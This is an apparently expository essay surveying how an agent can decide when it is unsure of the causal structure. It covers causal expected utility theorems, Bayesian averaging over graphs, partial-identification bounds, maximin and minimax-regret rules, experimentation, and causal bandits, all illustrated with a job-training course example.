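- Precise measurement: every event is exactly as likely as some standard event, and every outcome is exactly as good as some bet on a standard event, with the best outcome as the prize and the worst as the alternative.

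To these they add that choosing an action amounts to intervening on a variable of the true causal model. The theorem covers problems with finitely many actions and a best and a worst outcome. It states that an agent's preferences meet the conditions if and only if there are a utility function u, a non-empty family F of causal models and a probability distribution P_C over F such that the agent prefers a to b exactly when

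Σ_c u(c) · Σ_g P_g(c | do(a)) · P_C(g) ≥ Σ_c u(c) · Σ_g P_g(c | do(b)) · P_C(g)

with g ranging over F.

The proof treats every action as a bet on the wheel. In the course example, the best outcome is a job without the course, worth 100, and the worst is unemployment after paying for the course, worth −15. A job after the course is worth 85, as good as a wheel that gives the best outcome 87% of the time and the worst outcome otherwise. Unemployment without the course is as good as a wheel that gives the best outcome 13% of the time. Once we replace each outcome with its wheel, each action gives some chance of the best outcome and otherwise gives the worst. The agent prefers the action with the greater chance, which in structure A is enrolling, at 0.70 compared with 0.48 for staying away. In general the chance is Σⱼ P(Eⱼ) · u(cⱼ), where Eⱼ is the event in which the action leads to outcome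 cⱼ, and u runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

Up to this point, the argument is Bernardo and Smith's proof of the ordinary theorem. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues then divide each event Eⱼ according to which causal model is true, which gives P(Eⱼ) = Σ_g P(Eⱼ | g) · P(g). Assuming that choosing is intervening, they replace P(Eⱼ | g) with P_g(cⱼ | do(a)), and the formula follows by substitution. They argue only that the conditions imply the formula, although the theorem also states the converse.

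### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is weaker than it looks because it allows the family F to contain a single model. Any agent that meets Savage's conditions attaches a probability to each outcome of each action. A graph with one arrow from action to outcome, carrying those probabilities, satisfies the formula with P_C(g) = 1. The person who copies 0.8 and 0.4 from the records and has never thought about causes therefore fits the theorem, as if they were certain of structure A. Meeting the conditions does not show that an agent has reasoned about causes, let alone averaged over several models.

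Choices among actions don't determine the distribution over models either. If p is 0.5, the averaged chance of work is 0.7 with the course and 0.5 without it. Suppose that in a third structure, C, the course and the trait both raise the chance of work. The trait is as common as in structure B and affects enrolment in the same way. Among people with the trait, 82.5% find work after the course and 62.5% without it. Among people without the trait, 57.5% find work after the course and 37.5% without it. Structure C reproduces the records exactly, and in it the chance of work is 0.7 under do(X = 1) and 0.5 under do(X = 0). Someone certain of C and someone split evenly between A and B therefore agree that enrolling is worth 55 and staying away 50. They would also make the same choice as each other at any other price for the course or value of a job.

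They would disagree about other bets, such as one that pays out if a large randomised trial finds that the course raises employment by 0.4. The person certain of C thinks this bet is worthless, and the other gives it an even chance. If "structure A is true" counts as an event, the precise measurement condition fixes its probability by matching it with a stop on the wheel. So Savage's framework can yield a unique distribution over models, but only from preferences about bets on the models themselves. As stated, the theorem covers only the existence of a distribution. The difference also matters for learning, since a trial could change the mind of the person unsure between A and B, while the person certain of C expects to learn nothing from it.

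The assumption that choosing is intervening also differs from the other five conditions, which restrict an agent's preferences and could in principle be checked by watching the agent choose. It is a claim about the world, namely that there is one true causal model, that this model contains a variable for the agent's action, and that choosing sets this variable from outside. An agent could satisfy all five conditions in a world where this claim was false. The proof, meanwhile, requires a condition on the agent's beliefs, that it uses P_g(c | do(a)) when it supposes that g is true. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues assert that the agent's probabilities concern causal structures and that it treats each structure "as if it were the true one". All of the theorem's causal content comes from this assertion. As with their version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the conditions on preferences give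 no reason to favour the causal formula over the evidential one.

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues apply their formula to games in which the players do not know the causal model. Each player assigns their own probabilities to the possible models and uses them to average over what each combination of actions would cause. In a causal Nash equilibrium, no player could expect to do better by changing only their own action. For instance, two applicants might disagree about whether the course works, yet each make the best choice given their own beliefs and what the other does. The researchers' guarantee that an equilibrium exists requires, among other conditions, that any mixture of two available actions also be available. A choice between enrolling and staying away meets that condition only if the players may choose at random.

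### Inferring causal beliefs from preferences

Other theorems are meant to recover an agent's causal beliefs from its preferences instead of assuming them. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, start from preferences among interventions, including conditional ones of the form "if φ, do A; otherwise do B". Their method relies on the observation that if someone in a given situation is indifferent between setting Y to y and setting Y to y while also setting Z to z, they presumably believe that setting Y to y would already make Z equal z. For example, someone who is certain that a course would get them a job would pay nothing extra for a version with a guaranteed job.

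Most of their axioms restate principles about interventions as conditions on preference. Definiteness requires every intervention to lead to some value of every other variable. Centredness requires that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. Recursivity rules out causal loops. A more technical axiom, cancellation, ensures that the preferences can have an expected-utility form.

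The recovered model can be unique, meaning it determines what every intervention would do in every situation the person thinks possible. This happens exactly when the person's indifferences always identify a single value of Z. If someone doesn't care whether Z is z or z′, their preferences don't reveal which value they expect. This test for uniqueness makes Halpern and Piermont's result stronger than the causal Savage theorem, which doesn't provide one.

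But this requires an axiom called model uniqueness, under which the decision-maker is certain of the causal equations and uncertain only about external factors, such as whether this person has the trait. We can partly avoid the restriction by treating the structure as an external factor. For example, a variable S could take the value A or B, and the equation for employment could depend on the course only when S = A. This approach requires preferences over actions such as "if structure A is true, enrol; otherwise stay away", which are again bets on the structure. It also fails if the decision-maker is unsure whether X causes Y or Y causes X, because recursivity requires one causal order that holds in all situations.

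Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, drop the restriction and give the agent probabilities over complete causal models. They describe the 2024 theorem as a foundation for this, although its model uniqueness axiom allows only one model. Their agent multiplies its probability for each model by the chance that the model would have produced what it observed, then rescales the results to add up to one. This fails when every model the agent considers gives an observation probability zero. They illustrate the problem with the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras for the money, some escaped, and the city ended up with more of them. The governor's model did not include breeding, so averaging over variants of it would not have warned him. For such cases, Halpern and colleagues give the agent separate fallback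 probabilities for each set of models that the evidence might not rule out.

Psychological work by Neil Bramley and others suggests that people usually hold a single causal hypothesis and adjust it locally, for example by reversing an arrow. If that is right, the averaging formula describes few actual decisions, though it could still be good advice.

Economists have proved related theorems that recover a single graph. In *Causality*, Schenone (2018) lets the decision-maker choose which variables to set and then bet on the others. The bets directly reveal the decision-maker's beliefs. He counts education as a direct cause of earnings if setting education to a different level, while holding fixed every other variable except earnings, changes the decision-maker's beliefs about earnings. Given a few axioms, Schenone proves that exactly one graph represents these beliefs. His decision-maker is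 a researcher's statistical model, so he offers the axioms as standards for good analysis, whether or not ordinary people obey them.

Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, need less from the person they study. They observe how often someone picks each action after seeing different datasets. In their example, a doctor considers a drug that reduces amyloid plaque, a protein deposit found in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. In a simulated dataset of 80 patients, 40% of those with plaque are healthy, against 50% of those without it. But when patients are compared only with others who match them in having or lacking tangles, another sign of the disease, the healthy share is ten percentage points higher among those with plaque. A doctor who thinks plaque causes tangles will prescribe the drug, while one who thinks tangles cause both plaque and illness will expect it to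 do harm. By varying the data, Ellis and Thysen can work out which variables the doctor regards as confounders and the shortest routes by which she thinks the drug acts.

Their doctor also has one fixed graph. A doctor who gave each graph a probability of one half would expect removing plaque to have no effect in this dataset, because the two graphs' predictions cancel. This choice alone would not distinguish her from a doctor who thought plaque was irrelevant. With other data the predictions may not cancel, so varying the data can distinguish beliefs that lead to the same choice in a single case.

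*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a survey, describes Ambuehl and Huang's method for testing whether people's causal beliefs fit any graph at all, which asks subjects for every interventional probability among a set of variables. Someone who is unsure whether X causes Y or Y causes X will expect, on average, that setting X would shift Y and that setting Y would shift X. No single acyclic graph allows both, so a test that looks for one graph would count this person as incoherent when they are only uncertain. The example also shows that an agent that can set several variables sometimes needs a distribution over models. When the agent can set only one, as in the work of Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues, a single model can always replace the distribution.

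### When averaging changes the decision

In practice, analysts often pick the most probable graph and then treat it as certain. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, compares this approach, called model selection, with averaging. He argues that averaging matters when the analyst is quite unsure about the structure, the possible structures call for different actions, and the loss from a wrong action is large.

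In the course example, model selection means enrolling if p is at least 0.5, while averaging means enrolling if p is above 0.375, so they differ only when p is between those values. At p = 0.45, a person using selection assumes structure B and doesn't enroll, which is worth 51, while enrolling is worth 54. This gap approaches 5 as p nears 0.5. If the course cost 20 instead of 15, both thresholds would be 0.5 and the approaches would never disagree. When there are only two actions to choose from, the approaches can therefore disagree only if one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other, however uncertain the person is and however much the structures differ.

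Kaptein also states a lower limit on what averaging saves. It is the product of the sensitivity of the loss, the distance between the two best actions, the probability of the less likely structure, and the chance that selection picks the wrong one. This limit cannot hold in general. At p = 0.3 the chosen action under both approaches is to stay away, so averaging saves nothing. But if we code enrolling as 1 and staying away as 0, the formula gives a saving of at least 15 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.35.

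Kaptein's optimality result is sounder but more limited. Suppose the structure, then its parameters and then the data are drawn with probabilities that match the analyst's prior beliefs. The action that minimises the average loss across structures, weighted by their posterior probabilities (their probabilities given the data), then has the lowest expected loss of any action. As Kaptein notes, this holds by construction. Horii (2021), in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Causality Estimation*, similarly concludes that the best estimate of an effect in linear models is a weighted average of the estimates from all the candidate models.

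By a second theorem, which Kaptein calls frequentist, averaging minimises expected loss over all possible datasets and over structures drawn from the prior. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that averaging is best under any particular structure. If B is the true structure, a person who always stays away does at least as well as one who averages.

To test the approach, Kaptein simulated pairs of continuous variables in which X caused Y or Y caused X with equal probability. The agent had to choose the strength of an intervention on X, ideally in proportion to the effect of X on Y, and stronger interventions carried a larger penalty. He estimated the direction of causation in two ways. One uses additive noise models, which rely on an asymmetry. If Y is a curved function of X plus noise independent of X, fitting X as a function of Y usually leaves errors that depend on Y. The other fits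 a quadratic curve in each direction and compares how well the two curves fit. To estimate the probability that X caused Y, he resampled each dataset 100 times and counted how often the method favoured X → Y.

Over 6,400 runs, selection had a mean loss 0.103 higher than averaging. The difference was 0.144 with additive noise models and 0.062 with the regression method. It shrank by about 0.0001 per extra observation between sample sizes of 10 and 500, as we would expect if more data reduce the uncertainty. Higher intervention costs roughly halved it, from 0.186 to 0.103 with additive noise models and from 0.083 to 0.041 with regression. The size of the true effect mattered little with additive noise models (0.151 for large effects, 0.137 for small ones) but a lot with regression (0.100 against 0.023). Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.325 for additive noise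 models and 0.226 for regression, so averaging did not always have the lower loss.

These numbers probably overstate the benefit of averaging. The loss formula measures distance from an ideal action that already allows for the cost of intervening, then counts that cost again, which favors weak interventions. Suppose X does cause Y, the agent knows the size of the effect and gives this direction a probability of 0.9, and the cost is at its higher setting. Selection then takes the ideal action, a*, and has a loss of 0.9 · a*². Averaging takes a weaker action and has a lower loss, 0.734 · a*², even though selection was right. Also, in half of the runs the noise varied with the cause, which violated the main assumption of additive noise models.

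Kaptein warns that badly calibrated probabilities can make averaging worse than selection. This is plausible, but his example doesn't show it. He imagines two structures whose effects have opposite signs and a loss that disappears only if the intervention is strong enough. He writes that averaging might lead to an action near zero, which fails under both structures. That would happen if we averaged the best action under each structure, but the rule averages the losses, and an action that fails under both has the highest possible average loss. The two procedures give the same answer for the quadratic losses in his simulations, but not in general. In the course example, averaging the actions would mean enrolling 45%, which isn't an available choice.

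His motivating example is a job-training programme. His alternative to "training causes employment" is "employment causes training", which he explains by saying that people with better prospects seek out training. But prospects come before training and employment comes after it, so his explanation describes a hidden common cause, as in structure B. Training has no effect in either case, so the decision is the same, but the evidence that could settle the question differs. His direction-finding methods would not help with the course anyway, because he knows of no method that works well when X has only two values.

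### How many graphs there are

Real problems involve more than two variables, and the number of possible graphs then grows extremely fast. For n variables, the number a(n) of directed graphs without cycles follows a formula due to the mathematician Robert Robinson, with a(0) = 1:

a(n) = Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · C(n, k) · 2^(k(n−k)) · a(n − k), for k from 1 to n

Every such graph has at least one variable without parents. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parentless variables. Each of these may or may not have an arrow to each of the n − k others, which gives 2^(k(n−k)) possibilities. The others may form any acyclic graph among themselves. The alternating signs correct for counting a graph more than once.

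| Variables | Possible causal graphs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 6 | 3,781,503 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that evaluated a billion graphs per second would need more than a century to evaluate every possible causal graph on ten variables. That set excludes graphs with hidden common causes.

The agent can make its decision with much less than the whole graph. If no variables are hidden, adjusting for the parents of X is enough to find the effect of setting X, so two graphs in which X has the same parents imply the same effect. With ten variables, X has only 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of parents. The agent needs the probability of each set and the effect it implies. But the probability of each set is a sum over all the graphs in which X has exactly those parents.

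### Estimating the probabilities of graphs

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a graph G after seeing data D:

P(G | D) ∝ P(G) · P(D | G), where P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | θ, G) · P(θ | G) dθ

θ stands for the probabilities attached to the graph, such as the chance of work for people who enrol. The integral averages over these probabilities because the data leave them uncertain too. Averaging also tends to penalise needlessly complicated graphs, which spread their predictions over more possible datasets. Under common assumptions, P(D | G) is a product with one factor for each variable and its parents. Exact methods that store and reuse these factors can handle a couple of dozen variables.

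Beyond that, the usual approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a sample of graphs instead of listing them all. The program starts from some graph and proposes a small change, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow. It always accepts changes that make the graph more probable and sometimes accepts changes that make it less probable. How often it accepts the latter depends on the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. Over a long run, the share of time it spends at each graph approaches that graph's posterior probability, so averaging P_G(c | do(a)) over the visited graphs estimates the sum in the decision rule. But the program can get stuck at one probable graph if reaching another takes several changes that would each lower the probability on their own.

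Nir Friedman and Daphne Koller reduced this problem by sampling causal orderings of the variables instead of graphs. Ten variables have about 3.6 million orderings but 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. DiBS, a more recent machine-learning method, represents graphs by continuous numbers so that a program can search for probable ones by following gradients. Another recent method trains a neural network, called a generative flow network, to build graphs one arrow at a time, so that each complete graph appears with a frequency close to its posterior probability. Horii avoids listing the models by approximating the optimal estimate with a particular family of continuous distributions.

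*Bayesian Model Averaging for Data Driven Decision Making* (Papamichalis, Ray and colleagues, 2021) applies averaging to decisions where experiments are infeasible and only observational data are available. The method combines the data with the decision-maker's prior beliefs about the causes, infers a set of plausible graphs, and reports the risk of each intervention as well as its expected value. Reporting risk is useful because an average can hide disagreement between the graphs. At p = 0.5, enrolling averages 55 and staying away averages 50, but enrolling is worth 65 or 45 depending on the structure, and staying away is worth 40 or 60.

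Prior beliefs matter more here than in most of statistics, where enough data eventually outweigh them. The standard formulas for P(D | G) give equal scores to graphs in the same Markov equivalence class, so the prior alone determines their relative probabilities. Suppose the data point clearly to the class that contains A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. Setting A affects C only in the first graph. If the prior gives all graphs equal probability, the probability that setting A affects C stays at 1/3 however much data arrive. If the prior gives all orderings equal probability, as in the simplest form of Friedman and Koller's method, the probability is 1/4, because the fork is compatible with two orderings and each chain with only one. An agent that should act when this probability is above 0.3 would act under the first prior but not the second.

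In the course example, an analyst who averaged only over graphs of the two recorded variables, with no hidden causes, would consider X → Y, Y → X, and no arrow at all. The order of events rules out Y → X, and the strong correlation rules out the graph without an arrow. The analyst would become certain that the course works and recommend it to everybody. Including structure B prevents this error. But A and B fit the records equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves p unchanged, and whether p is above 0.375 depends entirely on what the person believed before looking at the records.

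## Choosing without probabilities for the structures

A person with no good reason to put p above or below 0.375 cannot get an answer from averaging. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, think people are often in this position, because data never include the outcomes of options not taken and there is usually little credible basis for a prior about what is missing. Following Daniel Ellsberg, economists call it ambiguity when an agent can list the possibilities but has no probabilities for them.

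One could adopt the simplest structure that fits the records, which is structure A because it needs no hidden trait. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and doubts that preferring them leads to good decisions. He would keep every possibility that the data and credible assumptions allow, then choose by a rule that works without probabilities. This requires a way to find all the effects compatible with the data.

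### Listing the effects in an equivalence class

If there are no hidden common causes, an agent can use a method called IDA, short for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent" (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is the kind of graph used throughout). Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, wanted to know which genes affect how much vitamin B₂ a bacterium produces, but had no experimental data. Their method has three steps:

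1. Estimate the Markov equivalence class. Its graphs all connect the same pairs of variables, but some arrows may point either way.
2. Find every set of parents that the action variable has in some graph of the class.
3. For each set, regress the outcome on the action and those parents. The coefficient of the action is its effect if that set is the right one. If the set contains the outcome itself, the effect is zero.

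In their example, the data leave three edges undirected, in the chain X₃ – X₂ – X₁ – X₄. Four of the eight ways to direct them would make two arrows meet at X₁ or X₂, which would imply different conditional independences. In each of the other four graphs, the arrows run outward from a different variable. X₁ has no parents if the arrows start at X₁. Its parent is X₂ if they start at X₂ or X₃, and X₄ if they start at X₄. So setting X₁ has at most three possible effects on the outcome.

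Listing every graph becomes impractical beyond about ten variables, so Maathuis and colleagues give a faster version that uses only the neighbours of X₁. It tries each combination of them as parents and rejects {X₂, X₄}, because the arrows from X₂ and X₄ would meet at X₁. Maathuis and colleagues prove that this version always finds the same distinct effects as the full list. It does not count how many graphs imply each effect, and someone who gave all the graphs equal probability would need that count.

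The output can be useful even when it contains several values. If they are all positive, the true effect is positive, and the smallest absolute value is a lower limit on its size. Researchers have applied IDA to gene expression data. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) describes it as useful for designing experiments because it can indicate which genes are likely to have a large effect.

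These guarantees assume that the estimated class is correct, which it may not be if the sample is small. The original method also assumes normally distributed variables, but *Estimating causal effects of time-dependent exposures on a binary endpoint* (2018) mentions an extension to two-valued ones. With only enrolment and employment recorded, the class contains X → Y and Y → X, which give the same employment chances as structures A and B. The order of events rules out Y → X, so only structure A would remain, as happens with averaging when the analyst leaves out hidden causes.

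### Bounding the effects when causes may be hidden

Manski's method allows any hidden common cause. Let q₁ be the share of people who stayed away from the course but would have found work if they had taken it. Let q₀ be the share of those who took it but would have found work without it. Then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × q₁

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × q₀

The records fix everything except q₁ and q₀, which can each be anywhere from 0 to 1. This gives the ranges found earlier, 0.4 to 0.9 with the course and 0.2 to 0.7 without it. Structure A has q₁ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.4, and structure B has q₁ = 0.4 and q₀ = 0.8.

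The effect of the course is the difference between the two probabilities, which lies between −0.3 and 0.7. When the action and outcome each have two possible values, this interval always has a width of 1 and includes zero. Without further assumptions, observational records therefore cannot show whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

Fairly weak assumptions can narrow the bounds. If the course never stops anybody from finding work, q₁ is at least 0.4 and q₀ is at most 0.8, so the effect is between 0 and 0.7. The analyst can also assume a limit on how much the people who enrolled differ from those who didn't. If q₁ is within d of 0.8 and q₀ is within d of 0.4, the effect is at least 0.4 − d, so enrolling is worth its price whenever d is below 0.25. *B-Learner* (2023) uses a different limit on hidden confounding to bound effects for people with particular characteristics. *Bounds on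 Causal Effects and Application to High Dimensional Data* (2021) gives bounds for cases where the analyst knows how common a hidden cause is but not who has it.

It can also help to have an instrument, which is a variable that influences the action, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose officials sent letters about the course to a random half of the population, and 90% of the recipients enrolled, as did 10% of the others. If structure A is true, this reproduces the original records. Among the recipients, 72% took the course and found work and 10% did not take it, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is between 0.72 and 0.82. Among the others, 36% found work without the course and 10% took it, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is between 0.36 and 0.46. Because the letters were sent at random, both bounds apply to the whole population, and the effect of the course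 is between 0.26 and 0.46.

In 1997, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found the tightest bounds that an instrument allows when all three variables have two values. A person's enrolment can respond to the letter in four ways (always enrol, never enrol, enrol only with a letter, enrol only without one). Employment can also respond to the course in four ways, so there are 16 types of people. A hidden cause matters only through the share of people in each type. The records restrict these shares, and linear programming finds the smallest and largest effects they allow. In the letter example the bounds are again 0.26 to 0.46, but in other cases this method gives narrower bounds than the simple argument.

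Levis, Bonvini and colleagues (2023), in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*, show that measuring other characteristics can tighten the Balke-Pearl bounds, and never widens them if the instrument is randomised. In their simulated trial, using two measured characteristics narrowed the bounds enough to exclude zero. They describe the example as somewhat extreme, because they would not usually expect such narrow bounds. The instrument's conditions also have to hold exactly. If the letters encouraged people to apply for jobs, for example, the Balke-Pearl bounds could be wrong. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) proposes bounds that tolerate limited violations of these conditions.

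### Dominance, maximin and minimax regret

Let V(a, g) be the interventional expected utility of action a if causal model g is true. Three rules use these values without giving the models probabilities:

- Dominance: reject an action if some other action is at least as good in every model and better in at least one.
- Maximin: find the lowest V(a, g) for each action, and choose the action for which it is highest.
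- Minimax regret: the regret of a in g is the best value available in g minus V(a, g). Find the largest regret for each action, and choose the action for which it is smallest.

Manski reports a consensus that decisions should respect dominance. With the letters, enrolling dominates, because it is worth at least 57 and staying away is worth at most 46. With only the original records, neither option dominates.

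The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in the 1940s, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler generalized it to maximin expected utility in 1989. Their agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, calculates each action's expected utility under every distribution, and chooses the action with the highest minimum. If the set contains every possible distribution over the models, this is the same as judging each action by the model in which it does worst.

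| | Structure A | Structure B | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol | 65 | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| Stay away | 40 | 60 | 40 | 25 |

Both rules recommend enrolling. Someone who averages with p = 0.3 stays away, because enrolling is then worth 51 and staying away 54.

If any hidden cause is possible, enrolling is worth between 25 and 75, and staying away is worth between 20 and 70. Enrolling is the maximin choice because its worst case is 25, compared with 20 for staying away. The largest regret is 70 − 25 = 45 from enrolling and 75 − 20 = 55 from staying away, so enrolling is also the minimax regret choice.

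The two rules can give different answers if fewer people took the course. Suppose only 30% enrolled, with the same success rates as before. Enrolling is then worth between 9 and 79, and staying away between 28 and 58. Staying away is now the better choice under maximin, while enrolling is still narrowly better under minimax regret (a maximum regret of 49 against 51). The records contain less information about options that few people have tried, so those options have wide bounds and poor worst cases, and tend to lose under maximin.

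An official who decides for many people can also divide them between the options. In the original example, Manski's formula for minimax regret assigns a randomly chosen 55% of people to the course. The largest average regret is then 24.75, compared with 45 if everybody enrols.

### Rules for whole populations

The official could also let people keep choosing for themselves. The value of this policy is known from the records. Under it, 60% find work and half pay for the course, which is worth 52.5 per person. Enrolling everybody might be worth only 25. Letting people choose is the best policy by both maximin and minimax regret if the alternatives are to enrol everybody or nobody.

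Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou developed an algorithm that compares treatment rules with current practice in this way. It assumes a limit on how strongly hidden causes influence who receives treatment, then looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss relative to current practice. Current practice loses nothing relative to itself, so if the assumed limit is right, the chosen rule should do at least as well, apart from sampling error. In the course example, the comparison depends on the limit. If q₁ is within 0.2 of 0.8, enrolling everybody is worth at least 55, which is more than 52.5.

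*Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) develops a method for learning minimax-regret rules from data when treatments can benefit some people but not others. In a common case, the best rule is to treat a person if the midpoint of the bounds on their chance of benefiting is above a threshold set by the costs and benefits.

Sampling error complicates these choices. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) considers an estimate Y with standard error σ, where hidden problems such as confounding could make the true effect differ by up to k from the quantity Y estimates. If k is at most about 1.25σ, the minimax-regret rule is to treat whenever Y is positive. For larger k, one optimal rule is to treat with probability Φ(Y/√(2k²/π − σ²)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If σ = 0.1, k = 0.2 and Y = 0.1, that probability is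 79%. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes the same progression and adds that when the possible bias is severe enough, the minimax-regret choice doesn't depend on the data.

Climate policy is a practical case of choosing among models without probabilities. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has found a reliable way to rank the models. Manski and two colleagues therefore applied minimax regret across models, weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

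### Bayesian objections and replies

A Bayesian can object that these rules depend too much on which models are on the list. Suppose we add a structure D, in which the course takes time away from job hunting. The chance of work is 0.5 with the course and 0.65 without it, but people with better prospects enrol more often, so the records look the same. Enrolling is worth 35 in D and staying away is worth 65. The choice under both maximin and minimax regret then switches to staying away. Someone who gave D a 1% probability and divided the rest equally between A and B would still enrol.

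Manski's approach partly answers this objection, because the set of possibilities comes from the data and stated assumptions instead of a hand-picked list. The full set of effects compatible with the records includes A, B and D, and both rules lead to enrolling when applied to the whole set. But the analyst still has to decide which assumptions are credible. Dominitz and Manski warn that if the set is too small, some actions look dominated when they aren't, and if it is too large, the agent keeps actions it could have rejected. They regard specifying a realistic set as the part of decision-making that requires intelligence, and they see no indication that current machine-learning systems will do it better than people. They admit that words like "realistic" and "credible" are hard to define.

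Bayesians can add that minimax regret doesn't really avoid probabilities, because with two structures and two actions it always makes the same choice as averaging with a probability of one half for each structure. However, the two rules disagree if we divide structure B into two versions, one where the hidden trait is persistence and one where it is family support. Minimax regret, though sensitive to extreme models like other worst-case rules, still recommends enrolling, because describing B in more detail doesn't change any of the regrets. Equal probabilities now give structure A only 1/3, which is below 0.375, so averaging recommends staying away. Its recommendation therefore depends on how finely we divide the possibilities.

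Minimax regret is also odd because an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the person could also start a business, worth 20 in structure A and 80 in structure B. The largest regrets are now 35 for enrolling, 25 for staying away and 45 for the business. The person stays away, although they would have enrolled without the business option. Maximin doesn't have this problem. A defender of minimax regret can reply that regret measures the distance from the best available option, so it should change when a better option appears. I think this explains the reversal but doesn't make it much less strange.

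Conflicts over time are a more serious problem for maximin expected utility. Suppose a person is confident that p = 0.5 and can also take a temporary job worth 52 in either structure. Enrolling is worth 55, so they plan to enrol. A friend then offers an opinion on whether the course works. The friend is right with probability r in both structures, but r could be anything from 0 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of structure A becomes r if the friend says the course works and 1 − r if the friend says it doesn't. Either way, it could now be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the worst case for enrolling falls to 45 and the person takes the temporary job. They knew in advance that they would do this whatever the friend said, so they would have paid to avoid hearing the opinion.

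One reply is to choose a complete plan in advance, with an action for every possible set of data, and stick to it. Wald's theory evaluates plans of this kind. "Enrol whatever the friend says" is worth 55 for every value of r, so it beats the temporary job. But the person has to follow the plan even after they come to prefer something else. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead require the set of probability distributions to meet a condition that prevents the conflict. In this example, meeting the condition would mean adding distributions in which p is 0 or 1 from the start. The person would then take the temporary job immediately, which is consistent but ignores their confidence that p = 0.5.

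The most familiar complaint about worst-case rules is that they are too cautious. Leonard Savage criticised maximin for its pessimism in a 1951 review of Wald's work and suggested what became minimax regret. Minimax regret is often less cautious, but it too ignores evidence that makes a structure unlikely without ruling it out. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of maximin can use such evidence if the evidence narrows the range of p. Under their rule, a person choosing between enrolling and staying away enrols exactly when the midpoint of the range is above 0.375. If the evidence shows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.4, the worst case is 47 for enrolling and 52 for staying away, so the person stays away, as they would if they averaged with p = 0.3.

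## Acting to learn the structure

More records of who enrols and who finds work would leave p unchanged, but even a small experiment could move it. Suppose an official picks people at random and puts them on the course. Each has an 80% chance of finding work if structure A is true and a 60% chance if structure B is true. If p starts at 0.3, one success raises it to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.364

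and a second raises it to about 0.432. That is above the threshold of 0.375, so the best choice changes from staying away to enrolling. Successes among volunteers teach nothing about the structure, because 80% of volunteers find work under both A and B.

### The value of information

The value of information is how much an agent can expect to gain by choosing after it sees some evidence instead of before. Someone who learned the true structure would enrol if it were A, which is worth 65, and stay away if it were B, which is worth 60, so before learning it they can expect 65p + 60(1 − p). If they choose without knowing, they can expect the larger of 45 + 20p and 60 − 20p. The difference is 25p below the threshold and 15(1 − p) above it, so perfect knowledge is worth at most 9.375, at p = 0.375. It is worth 7.5 at p = 0.3 and only 1.5 at p = 0.9. If waiting for a conclusive trial reduced the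 expected value by 3, the person should wait at p = 0.3 but not at p = 0.9.

Weaker evidence is worth less, and it is worth nothing if no possible result would change the choice. At p = 0.3, putting one randomly chosen person on the course has no value for the decision, because even a success leaves p below 0.375. With two people, there is a 44.4% chance that both find work, in which case enrolling is better by about 2.3. The experiment is therefore worth 1.02 to anyone who decides afterwards.

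Keeping one randomly chosen person off the course is worth 0.3. Without the course, 40% of people find work under structure A and 60% under structure B, so if that person stays unemployed, p, the probability of A, rises to 0.391.

Experiments can also leave the people in them worse off. At p = 0.3, enrolling is worth 51 and staying away is worth 54, so each person the official puts on the course loses 3 on average. Two people lose 6 in total, and the experiment is worthwhile if at least six others face the same decision later. Keeping people off the course involves no loss by the same estimate, since it already looks like the best action, and it still provides evidence about the structure. Often, though, agents have to try actions that look worse to learn anything useful.

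### Bandits with a known causal graph

Researchers study this trade-off through the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, an agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. Its cumulative regret is its total shortfall compared with playing the best arm every time. Its simple regret is the shortfall of the arm it recommends at the end. Simple regret suits a drug trial that leads to a fixed policy, while cumulative regret suits an advertiser that needs to earn money during the experiment. A standard method, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest total.

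In a causal bandit, the arms are interventions on the variables of a causal graph. *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) introduced the problem with the example of a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season she can control at most one of them but observes all three. An ordinary bandit algorithm would learn only about the action she took. If she knows that the three factors affect the crop independently and share no causes with it, she learns as much about irrigation from a season with naturally wet soil as from one in which she irrigates.

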